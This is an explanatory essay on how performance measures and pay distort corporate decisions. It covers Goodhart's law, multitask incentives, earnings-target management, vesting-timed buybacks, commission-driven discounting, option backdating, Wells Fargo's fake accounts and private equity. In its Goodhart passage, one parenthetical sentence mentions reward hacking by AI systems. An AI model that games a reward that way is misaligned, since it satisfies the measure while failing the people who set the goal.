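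Head offices often judge a division by a ratio, such as its profit divided by its assets. Suppose a division earns $25 million on assets of $100 million, a return of 25 percent. Its manager could spend another $20 million on a project that earns $3 million a year. If investors require a 10 percent return, or $2 million a year on that money, the project makes shareholders better off. But it would lower the division's return to 23.3 percent, so a manager whose bonus depends on the ratio will turn it down.

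Software companies usually pay salespeople a commission rate that rises with their sales. Kwak (2014), drawing on his own years in the industry, explains in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that a salesperson earns a low percentage until she reaches her quota for the quarter or the year, then a higher one, and then a much higher one. In an example from *Sales "bunching" and high-powered commission rates* (2019), the rate rises from 2 percent for someone who sells $100,000 of software to 25 percent for someone who sells $8 million.

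Two papers from 1975 supplied the phrases that people still use for what can go wrong. The management scholar Steven Kerr called his *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*, and one of his examples was the university that hopes for good teaching but promotes people for research. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, was writing about the money supply. He observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers rely on it for control. His remark is now known as Goodhart's law, usually in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (AI researchers have their own version of the problem, reward hacking.)

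### Paying for half the job

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strongly an employer should reward a measure that captures only part of a job, which Goodhart's law doesn't cover. They started from a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

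Here is a simple version of the model. A teacher puts effort a into test preparation, which the school can measure, and effort b into encouraging curiosity, which it can't. The school pays her p for each unit of a. She gets nothing for b except her own satisfaction, worth 1 a unit. Her effort costs her

(a² + b²)/2 + ab/2,

where the last term means that work on either task makes the other more tiring. She therefore chooses a and b to maximise

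pa + b − (a² + b²)/2 − ab/2.

She adds effort to each task until another unit would cost her as much as it brings, which gives p = a + b/2 and 1 = b + a/2. For rates between ½ and 2, the solution is a = (4p − 2)/3 and b = (4 − 2p)/3. Below ½ she does no test preparation, and from 2 upwards she does nothing else. If a unit of b is worth four times as much to the school as a unit of a, the results are:

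| Pay rate p | Measured effort a | Unmeasured effort b | Output, a + 4b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When the school doubles the rate from 1 to 2, the teacher triples her measured effort, but output falls from 3.33 to 2. The second condition gives b = 1 − a/2, so each extra unit of test preparation adds 1 to output but displaces half a unit of the other work, which would have added 2. If the school raised the rate to 4, output would return to 4, but the burden of the teacher's effort would be sixteen times what it was when the school paid her nothing for test scores.

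Holmstrom and Milgrom derived a general formula. For an employee who doesn't mind risk, the rate that leaves her and her employer best off together is

p* = B_a − B_b × (C_ab / C_bb),

where B_a and B_b are the values to the employer of another unit of each kind of effort, and C_ab / C_bb is the amount of b she gives up for each extra unit of a. Here p* is 1 − 4 × ½ = −1. The school would like to charge her for test preparation, and since she can avoid the charge by doing none, it does best to pay her a flat salary. This is true even if the tests measure a perfectly. As Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, earlier theories of incentives had trouble explaining why so many employers who could measure some part of the work still paid a fixed wage.

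Strong incentives are sometimes better. If b were worth only as much as a, doubling the rate from 1 to 2 would raise output from 1.33 to 2. The result also depends on the teacher getting some satisfaction from her work. Without it, she would put no effort into b at any rate of pay, and the school would lose nothing by rewarding a. The case for weak incentives is therefore more persuasive for teachers or nurses than for people who work only for the money. Kwak suspects that commission plans attract such people. If so, a company that has used these plans for years may have little unpaid effort left to lose.

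### Meeting the forecast

For *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal asked financial executives in the autumn of 2003 what they would do if their company seemed likely to miss its earnings target for the quarter. Executives at 401 companies answered, about a tenth of those approached, and the researchers interviewed 20 executives at length. About 80 percent of those surveyed said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance. About 55 percent would delay a new project, even if that sacrificed a little value. Only 8 percent would change their accounting assumptions.

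The survey also put a specific case to them. A company needs a return of 12 percent on its money and finds a project, no riskier than the rest of its business, that will earn 16 percent. Taking it will lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expect $1.90. The executives gave these average probabilities that their company would go ahead:

| Earnings per share without the project | With the project | Average probability of taking it |
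|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row. Executives were 21 percentage points less likely to take it when it would make the company miss the forecast instead of just meeting it. But the forecast can't be the whole explanation, because executives were least willing to take the project when the company was already going to miss by 50 cents and had little left to protect. Perhaps they were reluctant to make a bad quarter look worse.

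Executives cared about steady growth in earnings as well as hitting the target. Asked separately, 78 percent said they would give up some economic value to make earnings smoother from one period to the next. An executive of a prominent company said in an interview that the company had found four very valuable long-term projects and had enough money for all of them, but took only two because the chief financial officer was worried about the next few quarters.

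More than 80 percent of these executives cited the share price as a reason to meet earnings targets, and 77 percent cited a manager's reputation. Only 40 percent agreed that their companies tried to meet the targets so that employees would receive bonuses, and about as many disagreed. Companies often set the bonus target above the analysts' forecast, so meeting the forecast didn't guarantee a bonus. One executive said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." A measure can therefore distort decisions even when pay doesn't depend on it, if the people who hire, dismiss and invest are watching it.

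Most of the executives thought they were doing the right thing. They expected investors to punish even a small miss severely, since investors would assume that a healthy company could find an extra cent or two and that a miss meant hidden trouble. Suppose a delay costs shareholders $5 million in the long run, but missing the forecast would take $200 million off the company's market value for six months. A shareholder who plans to sell next month will want the delay, while one who plans to stay for ten years won't. So the executives may have been serving some shareholders at the expense of others, but any company that stopped on its own would have risked a fall in its share price.

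The survey recorded what executives said they would do, and those who replied may not have been typical. It also came soon after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, when executives had good reason to deny any interest in creative accounting. But people rarely exaggerate their willingness to waste their shareholders' money, so the answers about delaying projects are easier to believe than those about accounting. An auditor can challenge a company's accounts, but outsiders can't easily prove that it should have spent more on maintenance.

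### The quarter when the shares vest

Share-based pay was supposed to make executives care about value instead of accounting profit. An executive usually has to wait some years before her shares vest and she can sell them. In the quarter when many vest, she has a strong reason to want a high share price and less reason to care about the price afterwards.

It is hard to test whether executives cut investment because their equity is about to vest, since a board may choose short vesting periods for a company that was going to cut investment anyway. In 2017, Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen avoided much of this problem by looking at how much of a chief executive's stock and options was due to vest in each quarter. The board had fixed those dates years before, so they were unlikely to reflect the company's current prospects. Investment grew more slowly when more equity was vesting. This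 could still have been good for shareholders if the executives were cancelling bad projects.

Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, therefore applied the method to buybacks and acquisitions between 2006 and 2015, since later share returns give some indication of whether these were good decisions. They compared quarters in which the amount of vesting equity differed by one standard deviation, a typical difference:

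| | Buybacks | Acquisitions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual chance in a quarter | 37.5% | 15.8% |
| Rise in that chance with more vesting | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
| Change in return around the event, annualised | +0.61% | +1.47% |
| Change in the first year after | −1.11% | −0.79% |
| Change in the second year after | −0.75% | −0.37% (not statistically significant) |

Returns after acquisitions were also lower in the third and fourth years, by 0.73 and 0.62 percent. Chief executives tended to sell their own shares soon after announcing a buyback. Edmans and colleagues remark that it is hard to find a good reason for an executive to spend the company's money on its shares while selling her own.

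One example is Bazaarvoice, which supplied software for customer reviews. In June 2012 it bought its closest competitor, PowerReviews. Bazaarvoice's shares rose above $20, and its officers and directors sold $90 million of their stock. In January 2013 the Justice Department sued to undo the purchase on competition grounds, and the shares later fell below $7. Company documents had described the aim as "[e]limination of our primary competitor", so the executives probably had some idea that the government might object.

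The average effects are much smaller. If a company spends $100 million on its own shares and they then lag by a little under 2 percent over two years, its remaining shareholders lose less than $2 million. Acquisitions can do more damage because they affect the whole company, but an extra 0.6 percentage points on a 15.8 percent chance adds only about one acquisition announcement in every 170 quarters. Vesting dates seem to change only some of executives' decisions, and most buybacks and acquisitions would have happened without them.

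### Closing the deal early

Commission gives a salesperson a similar reason to care about when a deal closes. Suppose she earns 5 percent on the first $1 million she sells in a quarter and 15 percent on everything above that. She has already sold $1 million this quarter, and a customer is ready to pay $500,000 next quarter, when the deal would earn her $25,000. If she offers the customer a 20 percent discount to sign now, she earns 15 percent of $400,000, or $60,000. The company loses $100,000 in revenue and pays her an extra $35,000 in commission.

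Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, measured how much a leading software company lost in this way. As Kwak recounts, he had records of nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average price of about $350,000. For each deal, he calculated how much more or less the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated the extra discount she gave to close it when it suited her. The discounts cost the company between 6 and 8 percent of its revenue.

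Pressure from senior managers trying to meet their own quarterly figures probably explains some of the discounting. A reader who had spent 25 years in the industry commented on Kwak's article that these managers cause most of it, and that salespeople can't usually give large discounts without approval. But such pressure would affect all the salespeople at once, whereas Larkin found that prices were lower in the quarters when a salesperson had her own financial reason to close a deal.

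Sales managers who supervise staff on quotas also have quotas of their own. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson 2013) studied managers at 244 companies who were close to reaching theirs. These managers had a personal reason to keep weak salespeople on and to lower those salespeople's quotas. Benson estimated that this accounted for 13 to 15 percent of the decisions to retain poor performers or adjust their quotas.

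Commission could still be worth its cost. Larkin measured what the scheme cost but not how much harder people worked because of it. If it made them sell 10 percent more, the company could lose 7 percent of its revenue to badly timed discounts and still come out slightly ahead, before paying the commission. In *Kinks as Goals*, Kuhn and Yu (2021) found that small retail teams sold more on days when they had a chance of reaching a bonus or a higher commission rate. Shop assistants have less control over prices and dates than software salespeople do, so the benefit may be easier to get in a shop. Kwak suggests that software companies also keep the system because experienced salespeople would see any change as an attempt to cut their pay.

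### False dates and false accounts

Boards normally set the purchase price of a stock option at the share's market price on the day they grant it. In backdating, the company records an earlier date, when the share price was lower. Suppose the shares stand at $100 today and stood at $70 two months ago. If the company grants an executive 500,000 options today but dates them two months earlier, she starts with a $15 million gain.

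In 2005 Erik Lie, a finance professor at the University of Iowa, found evidence that companies had backdated stock options. He studied almost 6,000 grants made between 1992 and 2002, and found that share prices tended to fall just before the recorded date and rise just after it. Executives might have achieved this honestly by arranging grants shortly before good news about their own companies, but part of the pattern came from movements in the whole stock market, which they could hardly have foreseen. Lie concluded that companies must have chosen some of the dates afterwards.

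From the end of August 2002, a new rule required executives to report a grant within two business days, which left little time to look back for a low price. Lie and Randall Heron found that the pattern became much weaker after that and persisted mainly where companies reported late. They later estimated that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated 23 percent of the unscheduled grants made at the market price before the change, and 10 percent of those made after it. They also estimated that about 29 percent of companies had manipulated a grant to a top executive between 1996 and 2005.

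At Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, junior staff falsified sales. The bank aimed to sell more products to each household and reported the average number to investors as a sign of success. Branch staff had demanding sales goals. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, found that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. The bank had dismissed some 5,300 people over such practices, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

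These accounts were worth almost nothing to the bank. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred fees, totalling roughly $2 million, or an average of $1.30 for each account that customers may not have authorised. In 2020, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion to settle with the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It admitted that pressure to meet unrealistic sales goals had led thousands of employees to provide accounts or products under false pretences or without consent. The commission also found that the bank had misled investors, because its published figure included accounts that customers didn't use, need or in some cases know about. The Federal Reserve limited the bank's size from 2018 to 2025. These penalties cost shareholders heavily, although the bank had adopted the measure to make them richer.

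Legal behavior may do more damage than scandals like these. Graham and colleagues assert that companies destroy more value through legal efforts to meet their earnings targets than the famous accounting frauds did. Their survey asked executives what they would do, so it can't establish this, but the claim is plausible because most said they would make such efforts and few executives commit fraud.

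### Better measures and longer vesting

A company can fix some measures fairly easily. In the example of the division that earned 25 percent, head office could judge the manager by profit minus a charge for the capital she uses. Taking the project would then raise her score from $15 million to $16 million, so she would take it. A software company could pay the same rate of commission on every sale. Its salespeople would then have much less reason to move deals between quarters, though they might also have less reason to work hard late in the year.

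The usual proposal for executives is to make them wait longer for their shares. In 2018 Britain's corporate governance code raised the minimum period from three years to five. The results for acquisitions give this some support, because returns were still lower in the fourth year, after a three-year period would have ended. Ladika and Sautner, in research that Edmans and colleagues cite, found that some American companies invested less after a new accounting rule led them to let their executives' options vest early. Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal compared companies whose shareholders had narrowly approved proposals for longer-term executive pay with companies whose shareholders had narrowly rejected them. They reported in 2017 that where the proposals had passed, profits fell slightly at first, but profits and company value were higher later.

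Longer vesting has limits. Shares that vest after five years still vest on a particular day, so boards need to spread the dates out. Executives also value pay less if they have to wait for it and might lose it, so they may ask for more. Longer vesting also does little about the market's reaction to a missed forecast, which was the reason executives in the survey gave most often for meeting forecasts.

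Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest changing the job instead of the measure. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. It can also let people own what they look after. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King ran about 30 percent of their restaurants themselves and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of each dollar of sales, while managers of the company's own restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee who neglects her restaurant loses part of its resale value, so the company can safely give her a strong incentive to increase sales. A manager who doesn't own the restaurant might let it run down if she were given the same incentive.

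Branch staff at a bank don't own its relationships with customers, and the bank can count accounts much more easily than it can tell whether they gave good advice. In October 2016 Wells Fargo abolished product sales goals for its branch staff, which is close to the policy that follows from the model.

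## Where did shareholder value take hold most fully?

Large American companies did more for their shareholders than the unused pay plans and falsified bank accounts suggest. In the 1980s many of them sold businesses their managers had spent decades assembling, and they later paid out most of their profits to shareholders. The largest changes came where outsiders bought enough of a company to give its managers orders.

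### The end of the conglomerate

Managers who want to run bigger companies have little reason to break them up, so the decline of the conglomerates is good evidence that shareholders sometimes prevailed over managers. In *The Decline and Fall of the Conglomerate Firm in the 1980s* (1994), the sociologists Gerald Davis, Kristina Diekmann and Catherine Tinsley followed the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American industrial companies, through the decade. More than a quarter of the companies received takeover bids, and diversified companies were more likely to be targets. Buyers commonly sold the unrelated parts to companies already in those industries. Companies that stayed independent also narrowed their range of businesses, and average diversification fell by about a third.

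*Industrial De-Diversification and its Consequences for Productivity* describes the same change using Census Bureau data on individual factories. In the second half of the 1980s, the average number of industries per company fell by 14 percent and the share of companies in only one industry rose by 54 percent. This was partly because new companies were much less diversified than those that disappeared, but companies that lasted through the period also left industries. Among companies with the same number of factories, the more diversified ones were less productive.

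It is less certain that shareholders had been losing much. Philip Berger and Eli Ofek estimated in 1995 that conglomerates sold for 13 to 15 percent less than comparable separate businesses. Later researchers argued that struggling companies are more likely to diversify, which could explain the discount. The Reagan administration had also relaxed antitrust enforcement, so managers could now give up unrelated businesses and still grow by buying rivals.

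The change lasted, however. According to the magazine *Financial History* (2026), 3M and Honeywell were the only S&P 500 companies still counted as industrial conglomerates early that year. By September Honeywell's aerospace business had its own stock market listing, as S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Bloom Energy, Illumina, and Everpure Set to Join S&P 500* (2026) shows. The category leaves out some very diversified companies, such as Berkshire Hathaway, which owns insurers, a railway and a chocolate maker.

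Boards also came to judge chief executives by whether they cut staff and narrowed the business. Shin, Lee and Bansal (2022), in *From a shareholder to stakeholder orientation*, studied dismissals at large American companies from 1980 to 2015. Before the 2000s, a chief executive with poor results was less likely to lose her job if the company had taken these steps, and more likely to lose it if the company was active in social causes. After the early 2000s, cutting staff and narrowing the business no longer protected her, but social activity did.

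These boards didn't just state the shareholder goal but used it to decide whom to dismiss. Yet they excused executives whose companies had done badly. Shin and colleagues note a lack of evidence that cutting staff improved companies' performance, so an executive could keep her job by making cuts that investors approved of, whether or not the cuts made them richer.

### Paying out the profits

The economist William Lazonick says companies have moved since the 1970s from "retain and reinvest" to "downsize and distribute". In *Profits Without Prosperity* (2014), he found that 449 companies in the S&P 500 spent 54 percent of their profits on completed buybacks and another 37 percent on dividends between 2003 and 2012.

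The amounts have grown since. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2025) counted $1.02 trillion of buybacks and $665 billion of dividends by S&P 500 companies in the year to September 2025, together 84 percent of their reported earnings. *Equity Buybacks*, an analysis by the investment manager Neuberger, gives $1.10 trillion of buybacks for the year to June 2026. These are records in dollars, but share prices have risen faster, so buybacks fell from 3.8 percent of the companies' market value in 2018 to 1.8 percent in the year to September 2025.

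Gross payouts also overstate how much money leaves companies. If a company buys back $100 million of its shares and issues $60 million of new ones to employees and investors, shareholders as a group have taken out only $40 million. Jesse Fried and Charles Wang made this point in a 2018 reply to Lazonick. From 2007 to 2016, S&P 500 companies paid out 96 percent of their profits, but after subtracting new shares, Fried and Wang put the net payout at about half of profits. For all listed American companies the net figure was 41 percent, because smaller companies raise more from shareholders than they return. Companies subtract research spending and wages when they calculate profits, so a high payout doesn't mean they have stopped investing.

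Subtracting new shares may make less difference for the largest companies today. Since 2023, the United States has taxed buybacks, minus new issues, at 1 percent. S&P Dow Jones Indices' quarterly estimates of the tax add up to $8.74 billion for the year to September 2025, which implies about $874 billion of net buybacks. Adding dividends would bring net payouts to 77 percent of earnings. This figure and the earlier one may count new shares differently, so they don't establish that net payouts have risen.

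Jensen wanted companies with more cash than good projects to make large payouts. Managers who valued size above everything would have kept the money. But a buyback can also help an executive reach a target for earnings per share, and the totals don't show how much of the money had a better use inside the company. Recent figures suggest that some companies weigh the alternatives. Neuberger reports that the companies spending most on AI equipment cut their buybacks by 32 percent, to $85 billion, as their investment rose. Whether this benefits shareholders depends on what the equipment earns.

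### What managers learned at business school

A chief executive might hold down wages because her pay depends on the share price, or because she was trained to see this as part of the job. *Eclipse of Rent-Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) examined what happened after companies in the United States and Denmark appointed a chief executive with a business degree. Within five years, wages were 6 percent lower in the American companies and 3 percent lower in the Danish ones than in companies under other managers. The labour share, the part of value added that goes to workers, fell by 5 percentage points in the United States and 3 in Denmark.

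Value added is roughly a company's sales minus what it pays other businesses for supplies. If a company has value added of $100 million a year, a 5-point fall in the workers' share takes $5 million a year from them. Acemoglu and colleagues found that the workers' loss came with no increase in the growth of output, investment or employment. Shareholders could gain here simply because employees received less, whereas Jensen took a rise in firm value as a sign that resources were being used better.

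Acemoglu and colleagues considered the possibility that a board already planning to cut wages might choose a business graduate to do it. They found that companies that appointed business graduates had not been on a different path from other companies beforehand, and they also studied changes of management that followed a retirement or a death. In addition, they used the fact that companies of similar size in the same region and industry tended to start hiring business graduates at around the same time, so a company's appointment partly reflected what its neighbours were doing.

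People who dislike sharing profits with workers may still be the ones who choose to study business. To separate what students learned from what they were already like, Acemoglu and colleagues used the influence of role models on Danish students' choice of subject. Suppose two students have similar attitudes, but one takes a business degree because someone she admires did. If she later pays her workers less than the other student does, her education is a better explanation than her character. This comparison works only if the role model didn't change her attitude to workers in some other way. On this evidence, Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the effect to the practices and values that managers learned in business education.

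An MBA also teaches accounting and negotiation, so having one is not a direct measure of belief in shareholder value. But the date of the degree seems to matter. Shin and colleagues cite research by Jiwook Jung and Taekjin Shin showing that chief executives who took MBAs in the 1980s, when business schools were adopting agency theory, were less inclined to buy unrelated businesses than those who had taken them earlier. Business schools taught accounting and negotiation in both periods, so those subjects probably don't explain the difference.

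Paying chief executives in shares and options can also lower workers' wages. In *Three Essays on the Economics of Corporate Governance*, Huang (2020) studied this effect using the 1993 law that limited the tax deduction for an executive's salary to $1 million. The law gave companies whose chief executives earned about that much a new reason to pay them in shares and options. Huang estimated that raising the ratio of such pay to salary by one unit, say from 1:1 to 2:1, lowered average wages at the company by 4 percent. The effect was larger where competition was stronger. The estimate assumes that companies near the limit did not differ in other ways that affected wages.

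Managers therefore seem to have adopted the goal as their own, as well as responding to rewards for it. The Danish result is especially useful evidence because Danish executives have generally received much less of their pay in shares than American ones.

### Activist hedge funds

A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people. An activist hedge fund buys a stake in a company, often 5 to 10 percent, and demands changes such as a buyback, the sale of a division or new directors. Unlike a raider, it doesn't need enough money to buy the whole company, because it can ask the pension funds and mutual funds that own most of the other shares to support it. In 2013 Carl Icahn, who had been a raider in the 1980s, bought a small stake in Apple and campaigned for larger buybacks.

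In *The Long-Term Effects of Hedge Fund Activism* (2015), Lucian Bebchuk, Alon Brav and Wei Jiang studied about 2,000 campaigns from 1994 to 2007. Share prices rose by about 6 percent around the time a fund disclosed its stake. Bebchuk and colleagues followed the companies for five years and found no reversal of this gain, which should have disappeared if activists were raising prices in ways that hurt companies later. Operating performance improved over the same period. They also found no later decline where funds had pressed for more debt or less investment, the campaigns critics feared most.

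Activists tend to target struggling companies, some of which would have recovered anyway. Martijn Cremers and colleagues found that the targets' value improved less than that of similar companies no fund had approached. Ed deHaan, David Larcker and Charles McClure reported in 2019 that the smallest fifth of targets produced most of the average gain in share prices. So activists probably didn't ruin the typical target, but the evidence that they improved large companies is much weaker.

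Strine (2017), in *Who Bleeds When the Wolves Bite?*, objected that this debate leaves out the people whose money is at stake. Most Americans who own shares own them through funds, and the fund managers vote those shares. Strine calls this the "separation of ownership from ownership". He argues that the managers focus on gains over one or two years, while the savers need their money for retirement decades later. The savers also depend mainly on their jobs for income. Strine cites figures showing that Americans on average get 64 percent of their income from wages and 11 percent from investments.

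On those figures, a household with an income of $100,000 has $64,000 from wages and $11,000 from investments. If activists raised its investment income by 6 percent, it would gain $660. A 1 percent cut in wages would cost it $640, or nearly all of that. (Some retirement income also comes from shares, so the household's real stake in the stock market is larger.)

Bebchuk and colleagues have a good answer to the claim that activism harms long-term shareholders, but Strine's point about wages can't be tested with share returns. In another study in 2015, Brav, Jiang and Hyunseob Kim found that productivity rose at factories belonging to activists' targets while wages stagnated. That doesn't show that activists made workers poorer, but workers received little of the gain.

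### Private equity

Private equity firms manage funds that buy whole companies, usually intending to sell them within a few years. They put much more pressure on managers than an activist with a 7 percent stake can. One owner controls the board, so nobody has to organise scattered shareholders. The company also carries heavy debt, often 60 to 90 percent of the purchase price in 1980s buyouts.

Debt also magnifies the owner's gains and losses. Suppose a fund buys a company for $100 million, borrowing $70 million of it. Leaving interest aside, a 20 percent rise in the company's value would increase the fund's stake from $30 million to $50 million, while a 20 percent fall would reduce it to $10 million.

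Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that in 43 buyouts from 1996 to 2004, the typical chief executive held 5.4 percent of the equity, and so gained or lost $54 for every $1,000 change in shareholder wealth. That is about 17 times the figure Jensen and Murphy reported for listed companies. With that stake, an executive who approved a project that cost shareholders $10 million and gave her $100,000 worth of comfort would lose $540,000 on her shares.

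Kaplan (1989) studied 76 large management buyouts, in which existing managers joined in buying the company, completed between 1980 and 1986. Over the next three years, operating income rose by 10 to 20 percent relative to sales. Capital spending fell, and the cash left after capital spending rose by roughly 40 percent relative to sales. Among companies for which Kaplan could find a later value, the median gain since shortly before the buyout was 77 percent more than the stock market's. He attributed the improvements to better incentives for managers, not to layoffs or inside information.

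These companies behaved much as Jensen predicted, although lower capital spending could mean either less waste or fewer good projects. Later buyouts went less well. Kaplan and Jeremy Stein found that more than a third of the largest ones completed between 1986 and 1988 got into financial trouble. By then buyers were paying higher prices and borrowing on riskier terms.

Steven Davis, John Haltiwanger and colleagues later matched thousands of American buyouts between 1980 and 2013 with similar companies that private equity had not bought. They found that employment fell by 13 percent in the two years after buyouts of listed companies, but rose by 13 percent after buyouts of companies that were already private. Productivity rose by about 8 percent on average. An earlier study by most of the same researchers found that companies under private equity both closed and opened more workplaces than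 other companies, with a net loss of less than 1 percent of jobs.

The difference between listed and private companies fits agency theory fairly well. Managers of a listed company with scattered owners may have kept more staff than shareholders wanted, while a family business may have lacked the money to expand. But funds choose which companies to buy, and they may look for different things in the two groups. Either way, pressure to serve shareholders doesn't always mean fewer jobs.

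Nursing homes are a harder test, because patients often can't judge the care they receive and the government pays for much of it. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), by Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell, Constantine Yannelis and Abhinav Gupta, studies short-stay patients covered by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Sicker patients might choose different homes, so comparing death rates directly would mislead. Because patients tend to choose a home close by, the researchers compared those who lived nearer to a home owned by a private equity firm with those who lived nearer to another kind.

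Going to a nursing home owned by private equity raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the 90 days after by about 10 percent. Gupta and colleagues estimated that this caused 20,150 additional deaths over twelve years. The homes cut nursing staff after private equity bought them, and the cost to taxpayers of each patient's stay rose by 11 percent. The method fails if people who live near these homes are sicker in ways that aren't recorded. Sean Shenghsiu Huang and John Bowblis found no significant drop in quality in an earlier study of long-stay residents in Ohio, so the harm may not extend to every kind of patient.

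Jensen's argument for maximizing firm value depends on customers being able to refuse a bad product, but a patient leaving hospital for a short stay in a nursing home may lack the time or knowledge to do so. The home can then become more valuable by providing worse care. Strong incentives make this more likely, for the same reason that paying teachers for test scores may crowd out the rest of their work.

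### Whose goal was it by then?

Companies changed more when they were under more pressure. Large listed companies under general pressure from investors sold unrelated businesses and paid out more cash, while buyouts changed staffing, investment and productivity within two or three years. The comparison is rough because private equity firms pick companies they expect to be able to change. But the quiet life that Bertrand and Mullainathan attributed to the average manager would be very hard to keep up under an owner who controls the board and wants to sell in five years. Stakeholders also had little protection, since executives who sold their companies to private equity rarely bargained on behalf of their staff.

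The private equity firm has goals of its own, however. Most of the money in its funds comes from outside investors such as pension funds and universities. They typically pay the firm about 2 percent a year of the money they have promised or invested, plus 20 percent of the profits, usually once returns have passed a minimum. A $1 billion fund that charged the full 2 percent for ten years would bring the firm $200 million even if its investors earned nothing. Andrew Metrick and Ayako Yasuda estimated in 2010 that buyout firms could expect about two-thirds of their income from sources that didn't depend on performance. A firm can therefore get rich by raising larger funds as well as by improving companies.

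Private equity firms get some of their income from the companies they own. Gupta and colleagues found that nursing homes owned by private equity spent more on interest, rent and "monitoring fees", which a company pays to the private equity firm for overseeing it. Jensen and Meckling used nearly the same term for what owners spend on watching managers. In private equity, the firm that does the monitoring receives the fees as income, and investors in its fund bear part of the cost unless the firm refunds them.

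Time limits also matter, because a fund usually lasts about ten years and must invest its money in roughly the first five. A firm with money left near the end of that period may make a poor purchase rather than return the cash, much as Jensen had accused oil executives of doing in 1986. Unspent money earns the firm no share of profits and may make the next fund harder to raise. In 2016, François Degeorge, Jens Martin and Ludovic Phalippou found evidence of such purchases in sales of companies between private equity funds. When the buyer was under pressure to spend, these deals did worse than other buyouts and cost the buyer's investors money.

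## Why did the single goal take hold only in part?

Decades of pressure made large companies serve shareholders more than before, but never completely. There are at least five possible explanations. Watching managers may cost more than it saves, managers may have had the power to resist, and the goal may have been too vague to guide daily decisions. Companies also consist of people with their own goals, and competition may be too weak to remove firms that don't maximise profit. More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different outcomes if owners pressed much harder.

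### When owners should stop watching

Jensen and Meckling's theory never implied that owners would get rid of all waste. Morck (2009) points out in *Generalized Agency Problems* that companies use audits, independent directors and similar checks only while the benefits outweigh the costs.

Imagine a company whose managers would waste $10 million a year if nobody watched them. Each audit team costs $1 million a year. The first team finds the most obvious waste, and each later team finds less:

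| Audit teams | Cost of the teams | Waste that remains | Total cost to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $10.0m | $10.0m |
| 1 | $1m | $6.0m | $7.0m |
| 2 | $2m | $3.5m | $5.5m |
| 3 | $3m | $2.0m | $5.0m |
| 4 | $4m | $1.3m | $5.3m |
| 5 | $5m | $1.0m | $6.0m |

The third team saves $1.5 million, so it is worth hiring. A fourth would save only $700,000, so the owners stop at three and put up with $2 million of waste. With five teams they would halve that waste and be $1 million a year worse off. If monitoring comes in small enough amounts, the rule is to add more until

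−L′(m) = C′(m),

where m is the amount of monitoring, L is the loss that remains and C is what the monitoring costs. At that point another dollar of monitoring saves exactly one dollar.

The remaining waste depends on the price of monitoring. The owners would hire four teams at $500,000 each, and all five at $200,000 each. The waste also depends on who pays. An investor with 5 percent of the shares who paid for the first team alone would spend $1 million to save herself $200,000. She would need more than 25 percent of the company to gain from hiring one team, and more than two-thirds to gain from hiring the third. This is one reason a private equity firm that owns the whole company can watch it more closely than scattered shareholders can.

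If monitoring costs are what held the goal back, then cheaper monitoring or a single owner should bring a company closer to it.

### Managers who could resist

Managers had several ways to resist, including poison pills, friendly state laws and influence over their own boards. The unused pay plans of the 1980s were especially common where the chief executive was powerful. If power is the main explanation, moderate pressure should make managers better at concealing what they do, while pressure strong enough to take away their power should make the company pursue shareholder value.

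Morck suggests a different reason why boards give in to chief executives. In the early 1960s the Yale psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give electric shocks to a stranger, who was an actor and felt nothing. A little over 60 percent continued to the highest setting, 450 volts. Many explained that they had given their word or felt a duty of loyalty. Morck thinks directors may defer to a chief executive in the same way, for example by approving an acquisition that she mistakenly favours.

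Giving such directors more stock might not help much, because they already believe they are doing their duty. Morck has more hope for independent directors and non-executive chairs, since Milgram's volunteers stopped obeying when authorities openly disagreed. But the comparison is loose, because the volunteers had to decide within minutes, while a director has years to form her own opinion of the chief executive.

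### A goal that doesn't choose between plans

Even a loyal manager has to work out what the goal requires. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that "profit maximization" gives her no guidance when she can't foresee the results of her decisions. Suppose she can choose a safe plan that will earn between $8 million and $12 million, or a risky one that will either earn $40 million or lose $10 million, with equal chances. The risky plan earns more on average but has an even chance of earning less, so neither is the plan that maximises profit until the results are in.

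An economist today would probably tell a manager to compare the average results of her options and adjust for risk. Alchian objected that the average alone ignores how widely the results could vary. Adjusting for risk answers this in principle, but she still needs to know the odds, and nobody knows them for a new product or a merger.

She can't rely on trial and error either. Alchian compared someone using this method to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. It can climb to the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound, because it would have to go down first. Business conditions also keep changing, so she can't tell whether a better year was due to her decision.

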